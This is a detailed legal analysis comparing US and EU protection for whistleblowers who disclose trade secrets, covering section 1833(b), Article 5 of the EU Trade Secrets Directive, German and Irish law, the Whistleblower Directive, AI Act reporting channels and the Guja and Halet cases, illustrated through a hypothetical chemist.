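Court custody addressed Loftus's stated fear that Unum might destroy the documents. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that Hillman also told Unum to produce a copy of Loftus's laptop drive. In February 2017 he excused Unum from delivering a copy to the court, but its lawyers had to hold the laptop until he ordered otherwise. The parties agreed to end the case on February 23, 2017, and the next day Hillman granted their joint request to release the documents. But for more than two months, Loftus's lawyer had to advise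 him without a working copy, and any agency that wanted the documents from Loftus had to wait for the court's permission.

Pircio was less exposed to harm from an injunction because the SEC already had his files when Clearsulting demanded that he delete them. He agreed to an injunction early in the case, but an order against him could not make the SEC return anything. Such an order can do more harm to an employee who is still asking a lawyer whether the law was broken, as Loftus was.

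A whistleblower facing an order to return documents can reduce the damage by having her lawyer keep a list of them, with their dates and locations, so that he can request them in discovery or tell an agency what to demand. The lawyer can also ask the judge to have the court hold the documents instead of returning them to the company, and to exempt communications with the government from the order. She should not delete files just because the company tells her to, since destroying evidence relevant to an investigation can be a crime.

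The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a court order the seizure of property without warning its holder, but "only in extraordinary circumstances," a requirement quoted in the *DTSA Seizure Worksheet* (2017). The company seeking the seizure must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary order and would destroy or hide the material if warned.

In *OOO Brunswick Rail Management v. Sultanov*, a January 2017 case in California, the company asked a court to seize a former employee's work laptop and phone. The judge refused because it was enough to order Sultanov to bring the devices to the hearing and leave them untouched until then. A whistleblower whose lawyer has already told the company that he is holding the documents safely would be unlikely to face a seizure.

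### Export controls and classified information

Export control and classified information laws still apply when section 1833(b) protects a disclosure, because they are not trade secret laws. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreign countries and to some foreign nationals inside the United States. Classified information may go only to people with the right clearance and a need to know. A discloser may therefore be allowed to give a private lawyer or local official a trade secret, but not a classified document that contains it.

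## What does Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive protect?

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive protects people based on why they acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret, whereas the section 1833(b) immunity depends mainly on who receives the secret and whether it stays confidential. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires courts to dismiss the holder's claim if the person acted for one of four purposes: to exercise freedom of expression, reveal wrongdoing, inform workers' representatives, or protect another legitimate interest.

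A directive sets the result that member states' own laws must achieve. An employee sued in Munich therefore relies on the German law that implements Article 5, and one sued in Dublin relies on the Irish law. Under Article 1(1), member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the Directive requires, but not by narrowing the Article 5 exceptions. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026), a University of Vienna thesis, describes the exceptions as the product of a hard-fought compromise.

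Suppose the company that makes nonstick coatings also has a plant in Germany. A chemist there suspects the plant is discharging the solvent into a river without a permit. She copies the waste records and the page of the recipe that names the solvent.

### The four exceptions

Article 5(a) protects the exercise of freedom of expression and information under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom of the media. A newspaper that prints the name of the solvent would rely on it. The chemist could also invoke it if the company sues her for talking to the newspaper, because the Charter gives this right to everyone. Recital 19, in the Directive's preamble, gives particular weight to investigative journalism and the protection of journalists' sources.

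Greens/EFA's *Trade Secrets* (2016), a briefing from the Green group in the European Parliament, shows why journalists wanted this exception. It quotes Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose files became the Panama Papers, warning that it would pursue "all available criminal and civil remedies" over the use of its documents. Article 5(a) would help a journalist in an EU country against the civil part of that threat. But Dubey points out that the provision has no precise test for when free expression outweighs secrecy. A court has to weigh the two in each case, so neither the chemist nor the newspaper can confidently predict the result.

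Article 5(b) covers revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. It is the exception written for whistleblowers and the one that caused the most argument.

Article 5(c) lets workers disclose a secret to their representatives, such as a trade union or a works council (an elected body that represents a company's staff). The disclosure must be necessary for the representatives to carry out their legitimate functions. If the solvent also harms the people who handle it, the chemist could give its name to a works council that deals with workplace health. She would find it harder to justify handing over the whole recipe. Recital 18 preserves any duties of confidentiality the representatives have. This exception does not require wrongdoing, and section 1833(b) has no equivalent.

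Article 5(d) covers any action "for the purpose of protecting a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law." The Directive gives no examples, but plausible ones include defending oneself in court and protecting public health or the environment. Recital 21 lists the last two among the public interests that trade secret remedies should not undermine. The chemist could therefore plead Article 5(d) if she cannot prove misconduct, but she would have to point to a law that recognizes the interest she was protecting.

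Three of the four exceptions cover acquisition and use as well as disclosure, while Article 5(c) mentions only disclosure. The broader coverage is a major difference from the American immunity. Article 4 of the Directive treats unauthorized copying of files as unlawful acquisition, but if the chemist copied the records to reveal illegal pollution, Article 5(b) can also defeat a claim over the copying. An American court might have to decide separately whether she was allowed to take the records.

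### What counts as wrongdoing?

Article 5(b) lists "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" alongside illegal activity. Those two words would be redundant if they meant only breaches of the law, so the exception should cover at least some conduct that is legal but seriously wrong.

In *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Protection in the European Union*, Abazi (2016) thought that the wording of Article 5 seemed to leave out practices that are lawful but deserve public attention. Her example was the Panama Papers, since setting up an offshore company is not illegal. Article 5 lists "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" separately from "illegal activity", which is a good argument against that reading. However, the list does not settle which lawful practices count as misconduct, and a company that used an offshore structure would deny wrongdoing.

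She also doubted whether the exception covers wrongdoing that has not happened yet, which is a more serious gap. Section 1833(b) refers to a "suspected" violation, but Article 5(b) refers to "revealing" misconduct, which suggests that there must be some misconduct to reveal. If the chemist learns that the plant will start discharging the solvent next month, she could argue that the plan is itself misconduct. Her case would be weaker if she only feared that a badly maintained tank might leak.

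Abazi's third doubt was whether the misconduct has to be commercial. Her example, borrowed from another scholar, Tanya Aplin, was poor hygiene in a factory that supplies frozen meals to hospitals. Article 5(b) is not limited to commercial misconduct, so a court should have little difficulty applying it to that case.

The European Commission's first draft, from 2013, covered only "an applicant's misconduct," meaning misconduct by the company bringing the claim. The final text does not require the wrongdoer to be the claimant. Michael Pircio, the consultant who took FirstEnergy's files to a lawyer, worked for Clearsulting. Under wording like the draft's, Clearsulting could have sued him and argued that the exception did not apply because any misconduct was FirstEnergy's.

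### Acting for the general public interest

Revealing misconduct is not enough. Article 5(b) applies only if the person "acted for the purpose of protecting the general public interest."

The Directive does not define "the general public interest." Abazi asked what the word "general" adds, since the Commission's draft had referred only to "the public interest," and warned that courts in different countries could give different answers. Stopping river pollution clearly qualifies. Abazi also takes a harder example from Aplin, an English case about claims that the chief executive of a major company had used its resources for private purposes. The shareholders obviously have an interest in knowing this, but it is less clear that the general public does.

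The word "purpose" also makes the whistleblower's state of mind relevant. Dubey reads the exception as excluding disclosures motivated by personal gain or malice. That reading is fair if gain or malice was the only motive. But Article 5(b) does not contain the word "solely," which causes trouble in section 1833(b), so a court that required a pure motive would be adding a condition to the text. If the chemist wants to stop the pollution and also dislikes her manager, she has still acted for the purpose of protecting the public interest.

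### Recital 20: relevance and good faith

Recital 20 states that trade secret remedies "should not restrict whistleblowing activity." It adds two points that do not appear in Article 5. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but cannot override its articles.

First, trade secret protection should give way to a disclosure in the public interest "insofar as directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity is revealed." The phrase leaves unclear what the misconduct must be relevant to, but the most sensible reading is that the secret must be directly connected to the wrongdoing. The name of the solvent meets this test because nobody can understand the alleged pollution without it, while the temperature at which the company bakes its coating does not.

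This condition matters when only part of a leak reveals wrongdoing. The patent lawyer Ralph Nack raised this problem at a workshop, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Adoption of the EU Directive on trade secrets*. The words "insofar as" suggest that a court should protect only the part that reveals wrongdoing, as an American judge could do under section 1833(b).

The recital also allows a court to excuse an honest mistake if the person "had every reason to believe in good faith" that her conduct met the criteria. Suppose the German plant turns out to have had a permit. There was then no illegal activity to reveal, so Article 5(b), read strictly, does not apply. The court could still refuse to hold the chemist liable if she had checked the public register of permits and found nothing. But the recital does not require the court to excuse her, and "every reason to believe"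 is a demanding standard that a chemist who never looked at the register might not meet.

The Commission's draft contained a further condition, that disclosing the secret had to be "necessary" to reveal the wrongdoing. Under that condition, the company could have argued that the chemist should have described the discharge without copying the recipe. The final text of Article 5(b) omits it. However, *EU Council Green-Lights Trade Secrets Directive* (Standeford, 2016) reports that when EU governments approved the Directive in May 2016, the Council, which represents them, stated that national authorities would decide whether a disclosure had been necessary. A judge could bring back a milder version of the test through recital 20, or through Article 7, which requires remedies to be proportionate, so the chemist would be wise to disclose no more than she needs to.

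### The dispute over the draft

In December 2015, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise text, and both sides of the debate attacked it.

BDI and BDA, the main federations of German industry and German employers, called Article 5's protection of informants "unduly strong." In BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016), they objected to the "dubious fundamental orientation" of the article as a whole, though they did not describe a case in which it would do harm. One such case would be an employee publishing a valuable formula to expose conduct that broke no law. The company could not get its secret back even if a court later ruled that the employee had been wrong. Unlike section 1833(b), Article 5(b) does not require the employee to go to a regulator first or to keep the secret confidential. At the workshop where Nack spoke, aimed mainly at lawyers and officials, a Commission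 official acknowledged widespread criticism that the exception was too broad.

The Greens argued that the exception was too weak. They warned in a briefing that whistleblowers facing companies that could afford long lawsuits would have to prove they had acted in the public interest, which would discourage people from coming forward. They wanted Parliament to postpone its vote until the EU also had a law protecting whistleblowers. Annelie Buntenbach of the German trade union confederation called the protection "insufficient." Martin Jefflén, president of Eurocadres, which represents professionals and managers, acknowledged some improvements but told the workshop that such an exception was no substitute for an EU whistleblower law. Journalists' unions joined dozens of other organizations in a statement describing the Directive as close to a "blanket right to corporate secrecy."

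One of the Greens' examples, Edward Snowden, was not a good one. They suggested that his revelations about mass surveillance would probably not meet the conditions of Article 5(b), but he mainly revealed government secrets, which the Directive does not govern.

Abazi's analysis partly supports each side. The employers were right that the final text is generous in some respects, since it dropped the necessity test and names no permitted recipients. But she considered the burden of proof its most worrying feature, because whistleblowers would have to show both that there was misconduct and that they acted in the public interest. She contrasted this with international good practice, under which the company should have to disprove these points with "clear and convincing evidence." That contrast is a little overstated, since the wording she quotes comes from a draft law that the Green group itself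 had launched.

Article 5 does not specify who bears the burden of proof. The critics were predicting how national courts would assign it, and their prediction was reasonable, because a defendant who relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies. Both sides can therefore be right, since the exception covers a wide range of disclosures, but the chemist may not find out whether it covers hers until the end of an expensive lawsuit. American defendants have the same problem when judges treat section 1833(b) as an affirmative defense.

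Article 7(2) of the Directive requires member states to let courts penalize a company that brings a "manifestly unfounded" claim abusively or in bad faith, for example by ordering it to pay damages to the defendant. Recital 22 mentions suits meant to intimidate or harass. But a company with a plausible argument about the chemist's purpose would probably avoid a penalty even if it sued in bad faith, because its claim would not be manifestly unfounded.

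Parliament approved the Directive on April 14, 2016, with 503 votes in favor, less than two weeks after newspapers began publishing the Panama Papers.

### Germany: is the disclosure likely to help?

Germany's Trade Secrets Act took effect on April 26, 2019, about ten months late. Dubey attributes much of the delay to political disagreement over how to protect whistleblowers, employees and journalists.

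Section 5 of the German Act rearranges the Directive's list, making protection of a "legitimate interest" the general rule and giving the other three exceptions as examples. The important change for whistleblowers is in the second example. According to JD Supra's *New German Act for Trade Secrets Protection Now in Effect*, it covers acts to uncover illegality or "professional or other misconduct" if they are "likely to protect the general public interest." The German word translated as "likely" is *geeignet*, which also means "suitable."

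This shifts the focus from the whistleblower's motives to the probable effect of her actions. Suppose the chemist reports the solvent purely to get her manager into trouble, and the report is likely to stop the pollution. Under the Directive's wording, the company could argue that she lacked the required purpose. The second example in the German Act has no purpose requirement. The company might still rely on the opening words of section 5, which refer to action taken to protect a legitimate interest, but this argument is weaker than the one available under the Directive.

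Mondaq's *What are the implications of the new Trade Secrets Act* instead describes the German exception as covering a person who acts "with the intention of protecting the public interest." That test was in the government's bill, but the German parliament replaced it before passing the Act. An employee who relies on an early summary could therefore think the law is stricter than it is.

The government's explanatory memorandum also supports a broad reading of "misconduct." Mondaq reports that one of its examples is systematic and dishonest tax avoidance. The memorandum also refers to activities abroad, such as child labor, that are legal locally but that the public regards as wrong. It does not bind the courts, but it is good evidence that a German whistleblower does not have to prove a breach of law.

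Germany has a good case that the Directive allowed it to drop the purpose condition, even though this gives trade secrets less protection. Article 3(2) treats a disclosure as lawful if national law allows it, and Article 5(d) protects legitimate interests that national law recognizes. Together they give member states considerable room to protect more whistleblowers than Article 5(b) does.

Germany also added to the definition of a trade secret a requirement that the holder have a legitimate interest in keeping the information secret. The Greens had predicted that the Directive would force Germany to abandon this requirement, which existed in its earlier law. Dubey thinks it is hard to reconcile with the Directive, because it makes trade secret protection harder to obtain than under the Directive's definition. If the requirement stands, the chemist could argue that the waste records are not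 a trade secret, since a company has no legitimate interest in hiding illegal pollution. But the company does have a legitimate interest in hiding its recipe from competitors, so she would still need section 5 for the page that names the solvent.

### Ireland's purpose test and its repeal

Ireland already had a strong whistleblower law, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, under which a worker's motives did not matter. In June 2018 it implemented the Directive through the *European Union (Protection of Trade Secrets) Regulations 2018*. Regulation 6 copied the Directive's four exceptions almost word for word. Regulation 7 added section 5(7A) to the 2014 Act, so that if a company alleged that a worker's report involved a trade secret, the Act would protect the report only if the worker had acted to protect the general public interest.

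A law meant to include safeguards for whistleblowers had made Irish workers worse off. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran argued in a briefing, summarized in the Law Society Gazette's *Whistle-blowers cannot disclose trade secrets except in public interest*, that most workers would probably fail the public interest test because people who report wrongdoing often have grievances against their employers or colleagues. This may be too pessimistic, since a person can have a grievance and still act in the public interest. Even so, a company could easily have used the test to shift the focus of a case from its own conduct to the worker's motives.

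The law firm Beauchamps argued that the Directive had never required this test. Article 3(2) supports that view. Because the 2014 Act allowed workers to make protected disclosures, Ireland could have treated those disclosures as lawful without changing the Act. However, the Irish minister who later proposed removing the test told a parliamentary committee, in the Oireachtas' *Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Bill 2022* (2022), that the Trade Secrets Directive had required it. He said the later Whistleblower Directive made clear that the test should not apply to people who follow its rules.

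Parliament repealed section 5(7A) with effect from January 1, 2023. The current text, in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2024), again makes motivation "irrelevant." Section 5(8) also requires courts to presume that a disclosure is protected until proven otherwise, which is the burden-of-proof rule that critics wanted from the EU. The official list of amendments, in the Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2026), shows no further change to these rules as of May 8, 2026.

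Regulation 6 still requires anyone relying on it to show that they acted for the general public interest. A chemist at an Irish plant who reports through one of the channels in the 2014 Act doesn't have to show this. Most insiders qualify under that Act because its definition of "worker" includes contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants. But a neighbor of the plant who gets hold of the recipe and publishes it is not a worker, so he would have to rely on Regulation 6 and meet its public interest condition.

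Irish courts must also consider the public interest and fundamental rights before they grant a temporary order against a defendant. A whistleblower can therefore explain her reasons for the disclosure before the court has decided whether an exception applies.

### What have the courts decided?

The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on what Article 5 means, but its main trade secret cases have not involved a whistleblower's defense under Article 5(b). Those that Dubey analyzes concern the confidentiality of bids for public contracts, a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, and public access to documents held by the European Medicines Agency.

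These cases indicate only generally how the Court might apply Article 5. Dubey finds that the Court tends to balance secrecy against competing rights according to the circumstances. This approach would be flexible, but whistleblowers would find the outcome harder to predict than under a fixed rule.

National courts have begun to develop their own case law on the Directive. A ruling from one country does not bind judges in another, and differences in national wording limit how far judges can rely on foreign rulings. For example, a German court's finding that a disclosure was "likely" to protect the public interest would not establish that the person acted for that purpose, as the Irish regulations require. A national judge who is unsure what "general public interest" means can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

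### Criminal charges and contract claims

Article 5 requires courts to dismiss applications for the "measures, procedures and remedies provided for in this Directive." Under Article 6 these are civil, so a member state can still prosecute the discloser. The Greens warned that governments could widen their criminal laws to match the new definition of a trade secret without adding the new exceptions. They noted that in January 2015 the French government had tried to make disclosure punishable by three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. That attempt failed, and Dubey describes the law France adopted in 2018 as purely civil.

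Whether a whistleblower has a defense to a criminal charge therefore depends on national law. Section 23 of Germany's Trade Secrets Act creates a criminal offense, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) notes. The offense requires a breach of the prohibitions in section 4, and section 5 creates exceptions to those prohibitions, so the chemist's defense should work against both a lawsuit and a prosecution. The defense would not automatically apply under the separate secrecy laws that cover lawyers, civil servants, members of works councils and others.

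Section 15 of Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* gives whistleblowers a specific criminal defense. A person charged with disclosing restricted information can show that the disclosure was protected, or that she reasonably believed it was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Trade secrets now protected in line with other intellectual property*, the offense in the 2018 regulations is failing to comply with a court order. The Law Society Gazette's article therefore appears to be mistaken in claiming that a worker who failed the former purpose test could face up to three years in prison.

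Italy changed its criminal code when it implemented the Directive and set heavier penalties for taking secrets by electronic means. A worker in Italy who emails files to a journalist cannot rely on Article 5 alone if prosecuted and would need a defense in Italian law.

Contract claims are another risk. Suppose the German chemist signed an NDA under which she owes the company €50,000 for any disclosure. Under Recital 39, the Directive should not affect contract law, so the company might sue for that sum instead of claiming misappropriation. She could reply that this would defeat the purpose of Article 5. Recital 12 gives her some support, because under it collective agreements between unions and employers must not restrict the exceptions, but it does not mention individual contracts. Article 5 also does not prevent the company from dismissing her. She would have to look to whistleblower and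 employment law for protection against both the contract claim and dismissal.

### Article 5(b) and section 1833(b) compared

The American immunity is safer for a person who reports confidentially and may be wrong. If the chemist confidentially tells an official about a discharge that turns out to be legal, section 1833(b) still protects her in the United States, while in Europe her protection might depend on whether a judge is willing to excuse her mistake. Article 5(b) is more useful to someone who goes public or reveals serious misconduct that is not illegal.

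| | Article 5(b), Trade Secrets Directive | Section 1833(b), United States |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Acquisition, use and disclosure | Disclosure, plus use in a retaliation lawsuit |
| Recipients | No restriction in the text | Officials and attorneys, or a court or similar body through a sealed filing |
| Required wrongdoing | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity; a court may excuse a good-faith mistake | A suspected violation of law for a confidential report; none for a sealed filing |
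| Purpose | Protecting the general public interest | Solely reporting or investigating the suspected violation, for a confidential report |
| Confidentiality | Not expressly required | Required, either by disclosing in confidence or by filing under seal |
| Liability blocked | Civil trade secret claims; criminal liability depends on national law | Civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law |

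## How does EU whistleblower law change the position on trade secrets?

A person who reports a breach of EU law through the right channel often no longer needs Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn of such breaches through their work. Under its Article 21(7), a report or public disclosure that includes trade secrets counts as lawful under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive if the person meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions.

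Article 3(2) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive makes acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Under Article 5, the German chemist can raise an exception when the company sues her for unlawfully disclosing its secret. If Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive applies, her disclosure is lawful under Article 3(2), so she doesn't need an exception.

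The Whistleblower Directive also fills two gaps in Article 5. Under Article 21(2), a person who meets the conditions has not breached any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report. This includes civil, criminal, administrative and employment liability (European Union, 2019, recital 91). The company therefore could not claim the €50,000 that the chemist's NDA sets for any disclosure, and a prosecutor could not charge her over the report. Under Article 24, no contract or company policy can take these rights away.

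A whistleblower still depends on national law, because member states had to put the Directive into effect through their own laws by December 17, 2021. Many missed that deadline. In *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans list rulings by the Court of Justice against Poland in 2024 and against Germany, Luxembourg, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Estonia in March 2025.

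### Subject matter and reasonable belief

The Whistleblower Directive covers ten areas of EU law: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. In these areas, the breach must fall within the scope of an EU law named in the Directive's annex. The Directive also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of competition, state aid and corporate tax rules. If a listed environmental law requires the permit that the chemist believes the German plant lacks, her report is on a subject the Directive covers.

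The definition of a breach includes acts that are not strictly illegal but "defeat the object or the purpose" of the listed rules, such as a tax arrangement that follows the letter of the law but frustrates its aim. It also includes future breaches that are "very likely to occur," whereas it is unclear whether Article 5(b) covers future breaches. Under the Whistleblower Directive, the chemist can report a plan to start discharging the solvent next month. A badly maintained tank is a harder case, because she would need some reason to think a leak was very likely and not merely possible.

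When she reported the information, she must have had reasonable grounds to believe that it was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Recital 43 supports protecting people who report reasonable suspicions without positive evidence, but not those who report unsubstantiated rumors. If the plant turns out to have had a permit, she keeps her protection as long as her mistake was reasonable.

The chemist must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the secret was necessary to reveal the breach, a test that Article 5(b) does not contain. She can easily justify naming the solvent, but the temperature at which the company bakes its coating would be "superfluous information," which recital 91 leaves unprotected. Recitals 97 and 98 refer to disclosures that were in fact necessary, which is a stricter standard, but the text of Article 21 takes priority and requires only that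 her belief was reasonable.

### Which channel?

The chemist may report inside the company, to an authority that Germany has designated to receive such reports, or to a relevant EU body. Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and there is no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 lets her go directly to the authority.

Section 1833(b) is more flexible because it covers a report to any American official. A chemist who gives the recipe to the local police in Germany may have used the wrong channel. She has a good argument that she should still be protected, since Article 11(6) requires an authority that cannot deal with a report to pass it on to one that can.

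EU and American law differ more on disclosure to lawyers. American law gives the chemist immunity for showing an attorney the recipe in confidence, but a lawyer she hires for advice is not one of the Directive's reporting channels. In the EU she would probably have to rely on Article 5(d) and argue that getting legal advice is a legitimate interest.

Under Article 16(4), an authority that receives a trade secret in a report may not use or disclose it beyond what it needs to follow up the report.

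### When may a whistleblower go public?

Under Article 15, a person who makes a trade secret public has protection in three situations:

- She reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
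- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the company may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with it.

If the solvent is about to reach a town's drinking water, the chemist can go to a newspaper immediately. If the plant has been discharging small amounts for years, she would normally have to report to the authority and wait before going to the newspaper, even if she had already complained to her manager and got no answer.

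It is unclear how inadequate the authority's response must be before a whistleblower may publish. Under recital 79, closing the file on a clearly minor breach can be appropriate action, so disagreeing with that decision would not necessarily entitle her to publish. In *Himov*, a national court asked the Court of Justice what "no appropriate action" means, but Abazi and colleagues report that the Court indicated the request was inadmissible because it contained too little information.

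Article 15 does not apply where a country has its own system for protecting people who give information directly to the press.

### Qualifying under one directive but not the other

The Trade Secrets Directive and the Whistleblower Directive differ most clearly on motive. Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive covers a whistleblower only if she acted to protect the general public interest. The Whistleblower Directive has no such condition, and its recital 32 states that a reporting person's motives "should be irrelevant."

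The Whistleblower Directive is narrower in other respects. It protects only people who got their information through work, although it defines work broadly enough to include contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff and job applicants. Its ten subject areas also leave gaps, such as workplace health and safety, which Article 27 required the European Commission to consider adding. If the solvent made the workers who handle it ill but never reached the river, member states could protect reports about the illness under their own laws, but the Directive would not require them to.

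| Situation | Whistleblower Directive | Article 5(b) |
|---|---|---|
| The chemist reports an illegal discharge to the authority only to get her manager into trouble | Protected | Doubtful, because of her purpose |
| She reports a discharge that turns out to be legal | Protected if her belief was reasonable | The court may excuse her but does not have to |
| She goes straight to a newspaper, without an emergency or a reason to distrust the authority | Not protected | Possibly protected |
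| A neighbor finds the waste records and publishes them | Not protected, because he did not get them through work | Possibly protected |
| She reveals serious misconduct that is outside the list of EU laws | Not protected, unless national law goes further | Possibly protected |

Dubey describes the directives as reinforcing each other, and recital 98 calls them "complementary." But the recital preserves the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive for disclosures "falling outside the scope" of the Whistleblower Directive, and that wording could work against a whistleblower. If the chemist gives a newspaper evidence of illegal pollution too early to satisfy Article 15, the company could argue that pollution is within the scope of the Whistleblower Directive, so she has lost the exception in Article 5(b) as well.

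That argument should fail. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss the claim if its conditions are met, and a recital in a later directive cannot repeal it. Article 25(2) of the Whistleblower Directive also forbids member states to use that directive as a reason to reduce existing protection. The sensible reading is that the whistleblower can invoke both directives and needs to succeed under only one.

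The Whistleblower Directive may also make the lawsuit easier to defend. According to recital 97, a company that sues over trade secrets should have to prove that the whistleblower does not meet the conditions, as critics of Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive wanted. However, Article 21(7) does not mention the burden of proof. Article 21(5) does shift the burden, but it deals with retaliation, which the Directive defines as occurring in a work-related context. If national law does not specify who bears the burden, a whistleblower would have to persuade the judge to follow the recital.

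### Acquiring the documents

Article 21(3) protects people from liability for acquiring or accessing the information they report, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence." Recital 92's examples of protected conduct include copying documents or taking them off the premises in breach of contract, reading a colleague's emails, and opening files that the person does not normally use. If the chemist photographs the waste records and reports them properly, the company cannot sue her for acquiring a trade secret unlawfully. American courts have not settled whether section 1833(b) gives similar protection.

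The recital's examples of criminal offenses are physical trespass and hacking. If the chemist guesses her manager's password to get the records, a prosecutor can charge her under German computer-crime law. She could still use Article 21(7) against a claim over the disclosure, because recital 92 preserves that defense. It is less certain whether the company could sue her for acquiring the records. The first sentence of Article 21(3) withdraws all her protection for acquiring them if doing so was such an offense, while the second leaves only her criminal liability to national law.

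Some countries make it a crime to acquire a trade secret unlawfully. If that crime counted as "self-standing," the exception could undo the protection, because a whistleblower who copied a secret file would lose protection for copying it. The term is better read as covering only offenses that do not depend on the information being secret, such as trespass or hacking.

### Breaches of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is not among the ten areas. However, its Article 87, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, provides that the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation." Someone who includes a trade secret in a report about an AI Act infringement can therefore rely on Article 21(7) of the Directive, if she meets the other conditions. Without Article 87, she would have to show that the same conduct also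 broke a listed law, such as one on product safety or privacy.

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date this protection begins. Six days earlier, a regulation amending the AI Act came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed several of the Act's main duties. However, it did not amend Article 87, and its only change to the Act's timetable was to the list of exceptions to the general starting date. Article 87 has therefore applied since August 2, 2026.

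The postponement still affects what an employee can report. Most rules for high-risk AI systems now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. A company cannot breach these rules before they apply, so an employee who reports today that a system falls short of them would have to argue that a breach is very likely once they start. But most of the Act's bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025.

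The AI Act also does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts the system or model on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A problem that exists only inside a laboratory may therefore not be an infringement.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It opened an online channel for whistleblowers on November 24, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The channel is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model, or an AI system the office supervises. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

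Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. Members of the public can use a separate form, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to identify themselves.

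Under Article 6(4) of the Whistleblower Directive, a report to a relevant EU body receives the same protection as one to a national authority. An engineer who discloses a trade secret through the AI Office's channel is therefore sending it to a permitted recipient. However, the office began inviting reports more than eight months before Article 87 of the AI Act applied. Anyone who sent it a trade secret in that period needed another basis for protection, such as a breach of a law already listed in the Whistleblower Directive, or Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive.

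The July 2026 amendment gave the office power to inspect companies' premises and order access to the AI systems it supervises. A company might then argue that a whistleblower did not need to send confidential files, because she could have told the office where to look. She could answer that the office needs some evidence before it opens an investigation, and that the company might delete the files first.

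### Guja and Halet

Courts that apply Article 5 can also draw on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The court is separate from the EU, but its judgments bind every EU country. Its whistleblower cases concern Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the head of the press department at the Prosecutor General's Office had released two letters showing that a politician had pressed prosecutors to drop a case against police officers. The office dismissed him. The Court ruled in his favor and set out six criteria for such cases:

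1. whether the person had another effective channel for the information
2. how much public interest there was in it
3. whether it was authentic
4. how much damage the disclosure did to the employer
5. whether the person acted in good faith
6. how severe the penalty was

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) applied these criteria to a private company's confidential documents. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist tax documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. The documents became part of the "LuxLeaks" revelations about how little tax such companies paid. Luxembourg's courts convicted Halet of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offenses, and fined him.

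A panel of the Court upheld the conviction in 2021, partly because the documents added little to what other whistleblowers had already revealed. The Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, reversed this on February 14, 2023. Abazi and colleagues explain that it gave more weight to the documents' contribution to a European debate on corporate tax. It also accepted that Halet had acted in good faith, that other channels would have had limited use, and that a criminal conviction could deter future whistleblowers. Luxembourg's courts had given too much weight to PwC's confidentiality and too little to the public's interest.

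These judgments matter most for Article 5(a), the exception for freedom of expression. The EU's Charter gives that right at least the scope it has under the Convention, so the six criteria supply some of the detail that Article 5(a) lacks. Suppose the chemist gives a newspaper both the waste records and the full recipe. The pollution is clearly of public interest, but a judge would ask why she did not go to the environmental authority and how much the disclosure damaged the company. She has a much better case for publishing the records, because that mainly hurts the company's reputation, while publishing the recipe lets competitors copy its product.

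The last criterion can affect the remedy even if she loses. A judge might order the newspaper to take down the recipe but refuse to award damages that would bankrupt her. The proportionality rule in Article 7 of the Trade Secrets Directive supports the same approach.

The criteria are less useful for predicting who will win, because two panels of the same court weighed Halet's documents and reached opposite results. Abazi and colleagues contrast the Court's case-by-case balancing with the Whistleblower Directive, which protects anyone who meets its conditions, however much the disclosure harms her employer. The chemist is therefore safer under the Directive if she can meet its conditions. Otherwise, she can rely on Article 5 and the Court's criteria.

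## Are warnings about AI dangers covered when no law has been broken?

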